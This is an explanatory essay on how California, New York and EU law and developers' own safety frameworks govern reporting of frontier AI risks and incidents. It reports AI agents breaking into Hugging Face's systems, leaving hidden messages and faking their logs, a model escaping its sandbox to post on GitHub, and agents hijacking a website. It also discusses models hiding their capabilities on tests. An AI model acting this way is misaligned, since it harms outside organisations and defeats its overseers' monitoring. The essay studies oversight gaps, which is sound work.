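California, New York and the European Union each have a law that requires companies to assess the dangers of their most capable AI models and to report part of what they find. The European law also lets the regulator open a review itself. All three laws still depend heavily on the companies, because outsiders can see very little of an unreleased model.

The two US laws share their main definitions. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained one or started to. A *large frontier developer* also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Often only the company knows how much computing power it used, so it holds even the information that determines whether the law covers it.

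### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, with changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

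Each law imposes four main reporting duties:

- A large frontier developer must publish a *safety framework*, a document that sets out which capabilities or risks require which safeguards, and review it every year.
- A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.
- A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
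- A frontier developer must tell the state about any "critical safety incident".

State officials can notice a missing framework, a release without a report or a quarter without a summary. A missing incident report, like the dam operator's missing notice, is much harder to spot.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

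1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

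A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers harm that involves the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the New York and California laws use the same definition.

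The reporting deadlines differ, however. California's reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the developer 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one did. The second condition works like the words "required to be submitted" in the War Powers Resolution, so a developer that has the facts gains no time by failing to classify them formally. Both states require notice to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

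Members of the public can report incidents too, so an agency can learn of an incident that the developer doesn't report. But both agencies must review what developers send, whereas they can choose whether to review what the public sends.

Reporting does a developer little harm under either law. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's office within the Department of Financial Services review the reports and may pass them to other officials. Neither law lets the agency halt a model because of a report, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. Developers therefore have less reason to withhold a report, although they may still fear a lawsuit, stricter laws or a leak.

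The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million before passing the bill. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in the earlier dam example, a fine this small deters a developer from withholding information to avoid a costly review only if the developer is almost certain to be caught. New York's penalty for unreported incidents also applies only to *large* frontier developers, although smaller ones must report them too.

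Neither law expressly authorizes its agency to demand test results or inspect a model. The New York office can write rules that require more reporting, including further information after an incident. In California, the Attorney General would have to rely on general investigative powers.

### What the European Commission can do unprompted

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets before training starts, so the two weeks can begin long before the model exists. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold,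 but it must provide evidence, and the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model without any notification, based on criteria that include the model's size, its capabilities and the number of people and businesses using it. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation or an investigation by sending a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel is a limited second source because its members cannot demand a company's records themselves, although they can ask the Commission to do so.

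Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code.

A provider that refuses a request, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on providers began in August 2025, and the Commission could impose fines from August 2026.

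The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the breach.

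| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who says whether the law applies | The developer | The developer, which must register if large | The provider, or the Commission by designation |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| What the authority can demand unprompted | No express power in the Act | More reporting, if it first makes a rule | Documents, answers and access to the model |
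| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In principle, these powers make premise 1 of the argument for circumvention false. But the Commission, like a merger authority with call-in powers, still has to learn that there is something to review. Its designation criteria include numbers of users, which don't help with a model that nobody outside the company uses.

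### When the authority needs the information first

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes this difficulty as circular. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure, checks compliance and enforces the rules. For a model used only within the company that developed it, jurisdiction depends on the computing power used to train the model, its capabilities and how the company uses it. The regulator cannot compel the company to disclose those facts until it has established jurisdiction.

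Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, but the department could not send a request to a company it did not know was covered. The bill would also ban companies from deploying a model that had not been through its evaluation programme, but it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful model internally for years, in breach of the bill, and be found out only if an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

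This circular problem is partly legal and partly factual, and a legislature can fix the legal part fairly easily by letting the regulator demand information before proving that the law applies. American courts faced a similar argument in the 1940s, when companies refused to hand over payroll records until labour officials proved that the wage laws covered them. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943) and *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court held that the officials could subpoena the records first and decide the question of coverage afterwards. An AI regulator with the same power could ask how many operations a model's training took without first proving that it exceeded 10²⁶.

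The factual half of the problem remains, because a regulator must know whom to subpoena and what to ask for. Identifying the company is a problem mainly when it is obscure, but knowing what to ask for is a problem with every company. A regulator that has never heard of a model will not ask for its test results, and a general demand for "everything about your unreleased models" is likely to lead to a dispute about scope or thousands of documents.

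The EU has a milder version of this circular problem. The Commission sends its requests to the "provider" of a model, which generally means a company that has put a model on the EU market or uses one there in its own system. A known provider would find it hard to refuse a question about its other models. But a company that had released nothing in Europe could answer that it was not a provider, and the Commission would need some evidence that it was.

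### What registration solves

New York requires large frontier developers to identify themselves to the state. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contact people. The state will publish a list of companies that have filed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal opened in November 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must use it.

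Registration gives the state a contact at each registered company. It also exposes one kind of withholding, the failure to register, because a rival, journalist or employee can see from the public list that a company is missing. California has no equivalent and, as Kwon and Casper point out, relies on officials to work out for themselves which companies the law covers.

But the statement does not have to mention any models. A company could register on time, give accurate contact details and leave the state unaware that it had trained a model far more capable than its public products. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large". A spokesperson declined to tell reporters how the state would pursue companies that did not register.

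The revenue test can also miss companies that keep their models to themselves. Suppose a company raises $5 billion from investors, spends it on training a frontier model and uses the model only for its own research. It sells nothing, so unless an affiliate has enough revenue, it is not a large frontier developer and does not have to register, publish a safety framework or send quarterly summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the state may not know that the company exists.

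New York may be able to close the first gap without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office" in addition to the listed items, so the office could ask each developer to list every model above the computing threshold, released or not. A developer must renew its statement after any material change, which would then arguably include training a new model.

### Models that never leave the company

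*Internal deployment* means using a model only inside the company that built it. Developers use these models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, often with fewer safeguards than their customers get. Delaney notes in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them.

The laws in California and New York cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper find three weak points. The first is the word "extensively", which neither law defines. A safety framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The word could refer to the number of employees, the hours of use, the systems the model can reach or how far the company relies on its work. Daily use by 40 engineers for three months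 is probably extensive. It is much less clear whether running 1,000 copies unattended for one weekend would count, although that may be riskier.

The gap is limited because the word "extensively" affects only that review. The quarterly summaries cover internal use of any extent. A company also has to follow its own framework, so if it defines "extensively" there, the state can hold it to that definition. But the company would write the definition, and a cautious lawyer would set a high bar or leave it vague.

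Another weak point is that companies decide which changes to a model matter. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, connecting it to new tools along the way. By March it may be much more capable, although the company regarded each change as minor. Suppose a company treats a rise of five points on some test as substantial. Ten updates that add four points each would raise the score by 40, but none would count as substantial. Such splitting can happen without any intention to evade. Comparing each version with the last one the company disclosed, rather than with the previous one, would reveal a substantial change at the second update.

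The US laws are even weaker for internal models. Companies must explain in their frameworks when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure, but that disclosure is the transparency report, which a company publishes only when it releases a model. If the model stays inside the company, even a change the company calls enormous doesn't require a separate report. The state learns of the change if the company includes it in the next quarterly summary.

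The EU's Code comes closer to solving this. Companies that sign it must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their earlier case for its safety has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include access to new tools and more computing power at the time of use. Here too, the company judges whether that has happened.

The remaining weak point is that both US laws ask for a summary of the company's risk assessment without the test results or methods behind it, so officials have no technical means of checking the summary. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This deters outright lies, but officials without the data would struggle to recognize a misleading summary.

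The summaries may also come after a model's release. If a company uses a model internally for six weeks before release and reports every 13 weeks, there is only about a 46 per cent chance that a reporting date falls within those six weeks. In California, a developer can also choose a different "reasonable schedule" by informing the state in writing, according to Cal OES's reporting portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York requires its office to agree to any such change. The state's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

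A developer that never assessed its internal use would have nothing to summarise. But the laws require its framework to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. How strict the assessment must be again depends on what the company wrote in its framework.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what these reports should contain, because neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies it. They want developers to disclose how their internal models differ from the public ones, which tasks the models perform, how long they run without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how the company has tested its safeguards. Regulators could receive sensitive details in confidence while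 the public got a summary. Several of these items are numbers, which are harder to keep vague than a general assurance and easier to compare between quarters. Charnock and colleagues accept that some companies would be reluctant to reveal practices that might alarm a regulator, but reports from companies with such practices matter most.

Whether the EU Act covers internal models is open to interpretation. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's "own use". Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper think most internally deployed models would qualify, because a company usually has to connect a model to its tools and data to use it for work. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that do not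 affect outsiders, except for models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding by themselves, so the question will stay uncertain until a court decides it.

Even on the broad reading, EU officials may receive little information about an internal model. Kwon and Casper explain that the Code links detailed reports on individual models to their placement on the market. Before then, the main document is the company's general framework, which describes its procedures rather than what any particular model can do. The Code's incident reports are the exception because they cover a model's entire life, even if the company never releases it.

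### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without waiting for instructions.) OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them, but it had not told them to attack another company.

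Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report from August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then said so publicly, within days of Hugging Face's announcement. The day before that statement, it had disclosed a separate incident, in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted material on GitHub. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

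If the intrusion had been a critical safety incident, the 15 days California allows for reporting it would have run from 20 July to 4 August. But at a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes the hearing and its aftermath.

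The official's conclusion is easy to follow for three of the four kinds of incident, since nobody died or was injured and nothing suggests damage on the scale of $1 billion. It is more debatable for the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer. Outside investigators reported in late August that the agents had left one another hidden messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion does not seem to cover its evaluation, although KQED describes it as doing so. Someone would still have to decide whether the deception showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack on another company is at least some evidence of that, so a cautious developer might have filed a report.

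The case is good evidence that California's definition is narrow. It does not by itself show that OpenAI withheld anything, because under the state's own reading there was nothing to report, and the company told the public anyway. The legislature partly chose this result. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments had limited certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

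Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The outside investigators, however, looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation, which could look at the earlier period.

Another incident from the same spring fits the idea of withholding slightly better. On 4 September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, which nobody had disclosed until then. But whether OpenAI withheld the incident depends on when it learned that its agents were involved. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover that incident either, nor the cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

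RAISE would not have changed the outcome even if it had been in force. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but the law copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the 72 hours would never have begun. The EU's Code fits this case better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches without requiring deaths or a billion dollars in damage. If the intrusion counted as a serious breach, a signatory that identified its agents on 20 July would have had until 25 July to report.

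Premise 2 was false in the Hugging Face case because the victim noticed the intrusion. The agents attacked a technology company that monitors its own systems and was willing to announce a breach. A smaller target might never have detected the intrusion, or might have blamed an ordinary criminal. An incident confined to the developer's own network has no outside victim to report it.

### How wide the trigger should be

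California's officials have defended the narrow trigger. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That concern is fair, because models under test quite often try to get around their restrictions, and an office that received a report of every attempt would soon stop reading the reports carefully. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom added that the state had designed the law to be updated as threats changed.

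The defence justifies having a threshold, but not such a high one. If a report is required only after deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, the state learns of the incident too late to do anything about it and gets no warning from less serious incidents beforehand. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. Because so few events are reportable, a lack of reports is hardly evidence that companies are or aren't complying.

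Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers to report certain events within 72 hours if the events demonstrably increased the *risk* of critical harm. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Wiener is probably right, given that wording. He was also running for Congress when he made the claim, and he had told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong.

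*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 24 August that OpenAI was also asking the state to toughen the act, which the company had once opposed. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asks for stronger protections against models that get around a company's internal security.

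This proposal would extend the law to the period before release, when the Hugging Face attack occurred. Its test is reasonably practical, because a break-in at another company is rarer and easier to recognise than a "materially increased" risk. But the quoted passage covers only monitoring. A developer that monitors its models will have the information needed to trigger a review, yet the state will not receive it unless the legislature also changes the definition of a reportable incident. The test also leaves out models that deceive their own developer without affecting anyone else, and the GitHub posting might not meet it.

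A two-stage rule would address the state's concern about volume. A developer could send a one-page notice within 72 hours whenever a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, and a full report only if the state asked for one or if the incident caused harm. The short notice would take little time to write and read, and the state, not the developer, would decide which cases deserved more attention.

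Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November. They present the law as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. However, they conclude that California needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the means of evaluating models. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the law.

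Kwon and Casper see no independent mechanism for the "verify" half in either SB 53 or RAISE, and SB 53's requirement for outside audits was removed before the bill passed. In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks, and on 17 November the state's Attorney General announced a unit for enforcing AI law. But the centre will need models to test, and RAISE does not require developers to supply them.

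From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. As the state reads the law, the summary does not have to include the break-ins at Hugging Face or the German website.

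## Thresholds that AI developers set and test themselves

California and New York require large developers to follow their safety frameworks but let them decide most of what the frameworks contain. These frameworks work as oversight triggers. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, and tests its models for that capability. If it judges that the results put a model over the threshold, it applies the safeguards that the framework prescribes.

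A single AI company can set the threshold, run the test, interpret the result and decide how to respond. It can therefore avoid oversight without hiding anything. Similarly, a dam's operator who chooses the water level that triggers an inspection can avoid one by setting that level at 45 metres instead of 40.

Developers have a fair reason to keep this control because they know their models best and many of these dangers have no reliable tests yet. Two leading frameworks show how much a company can decide in advance and how much it leaves to its own later judgement.

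### What Anthropic and OpenAI fix in advance

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has been at version 3.4 since July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers the automation of research, currently only AI research.

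The research threshold is the most precise. Anthropic treats it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

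Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. They need approval from both bodies only if their case relies heavily on the argument that other developers already impose similar risks.

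An outside review becomes mandatory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the research threshold and the public report leaves out information that readers need to assess the risk. People inside the company or its governing bodies judge whether both conditions are met. The Trust can also request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels of danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates the current version to April 2025. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but The Decoder notes that management makes the final decision.

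| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty arises | Every three to six months, and within 30 days of finding a much riskier internal model | Before release at High, during development at Critical |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who outside learns of it | The public, from redacted reports, and sometimes an outside reviewer | The public, from safety reports on major releases |
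| What stays open | Which tests count and how strong the evidence must be | How much assurance is enough |

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, found OpenAI's listed safeguards against misuse sensible but the required level of assurance "very unclear".

A developer can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny, such as the April 2026 change that gave the Trust the power to request reviews. Others made the policy easier to satisfy. Anthropic (2026) reports in its change log that in 2024 it finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would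 avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

The largest change is in what happens after a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current version commits it to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. OpenAI similarly reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument has some force, but it also means that a developer can correctly detect that a model has crossed a threshold and still continue.

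### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. Suppose a model fails all 30 hacking tasks in a test. If it had a 10 per cent chance of solving each one, it would fail all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time, so a rate that high is unlikely. But a model with a 2 per cent chance would fail all 30 more often than not, and an attacker who can run it thousands of times needs only a few successes. The model would have to fail nearly 160 tasks, without solving any, for the developer to rule out a 2 per cent rate with the same confidence. A model may also perform below its ability on a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists hidden capabilities among the limits of its analysis.

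Some developers respond by reversing the burden of proof, applying the safeguards unless they can rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Suppose a company's experts put the chance that it has at 20 per cent. A rule that requires safeguards only if the model has probably crossed the threshold would not apply, but a rule that requires them unless the chance is below 5 per cent would. The second rule treats missing evidence of safety as the rewritten dam rule treats a missing gauge reading.

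Anthropic used this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, though it had not concluded that it definitely had. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, allowed a model to keep the ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

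That version took effect eight days before the release. Its one substantive change was to exclude more kinds of insider from the attackers that Opus 4's security would have to withstand. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it lowered a security requirement just before that requirement applied, while the company was being cautious about the threshold itself.

OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra. Under its framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that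 did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI had designated the model Critical by the time it released it on 3 September. The rule therefore brought in some protections several weeks before a developer waiting for proof would have acted.

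Anthropic handled another uncertain case differently. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold as the policy then defined it, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had identified and reduced the risks of models pursuing harmful goals. Instead, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The public got much of the same analysis without the company having to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

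This is a sensible way to limit the harm from a doubtful judgement, but the company still decided that "harder to rule out" did not mean "cannot rule out". Management makes the final decision on that question at both companies, and outsiders usually see only the cautious decisions. A company announces new safeguards when it concludes that it can't rule out a danger, but when it wrongly rules one out, the release looks like any other. A developer could make such errors easier to spot by publishing the number of tasks and the pass mark before it runs the tests.

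### Whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed

Anthropic's research threshold later received an unusually close outside check. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

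METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

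The measurement is too imprecise to establish whether the rate of progress has doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's wider study found progress running at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. A threshold of two falls well inside that range, so careful analysts could disagree about whether it has been met. The policy applies when Anthropic "observes or expects" a doubling, which is harder to establish than that a doubling can't be ruled out. Under the standard the company had used for Opus 4, the doubt in the private report would probably have been enough to trigger the policy.

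Outsiders can also do little to check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster. His concern is legitimate, but a confidential channel to a regulator would address it better than redaction does.

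On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had now determined it met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its current models. In a safety report dated 9 November, Anthropic had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

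The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress, but they leave unclear whether the mandatory outside review now applies. The policy requires that review for a report covering a *model* that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says no released model has. Anthropic gave METR access before reaching any such conclusion, so it may well commission a review anyway. A clearer rule would require a review as soon as the company makes the determination, on whatever basis.

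Anthropic has since postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei called this a precaution and denied that any incident had prompted it. The delay is substantial because the leading American AI companies are often only months apart. Amodei also wants a law that would let regulators block the training or internal use of models whose risks they consider unacceptable. Regulators would then make the final judgement instead of companies like his own.

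### The complaints about OpenAI's releases

Once the law requires a company to follow its own framework, outsiders can accuse it of breaking rules it wrote. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has repeatedly accused OpenAI of this in 2026.

The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February and treated as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that, because of this rating, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If so, the company had broken SB 53.

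OpenAI denied breaking the law. It told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, it had said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think the model had that ability.

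The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. This is the better argument because, even if OpenAI always meant the narrower rule, explaining it only at release gave nobody a chance to object beforehand. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write them clearly, but SB 53 does not include one.

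A second set of allegations followed in September, after Astra's release. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it said explained how its safety practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model for the risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and to give it a tier from one to three in each category.

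The safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September contained no tiers. OpenAI assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework instead. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, a danger that OpenAI's agents had recently illustrated by breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" of its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It added that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

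This complaint looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it does not depend on what the model could do. Anyone can check that the tiers are missing from the three safety reports. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, and the dispute would then be about whether it had to publish them. But in its reply, as Forlini reports it, OpenAI does not explain where the tiers are. It refers to a different framework, which is a weak answer to the charge that it did not follow this one.

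In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the first complaint, according to Fortune. Prosecutors often have good reasons for taking this position, but it leaves the public unable to tell an active investigation from a complaint that nobody has opened. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a very low floor by letting companies write their own rules. This can also give developers a reason to promise less. If only detailed commitments lead to complaints, the next framework will probably be vaguer.

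### Boards that rely on management for information

Companies also create internal bodies to check management's decisions. These bodies can have considerable power, but they usually learn about the company's models from the managers they supervise.

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's release of models above a certain capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without this approval. Microsoft at first denied this but later conceded that the test had taken place. According to a 2025 book by the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, found that it had approved only one.

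OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Toner, who lost her board seat, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection.

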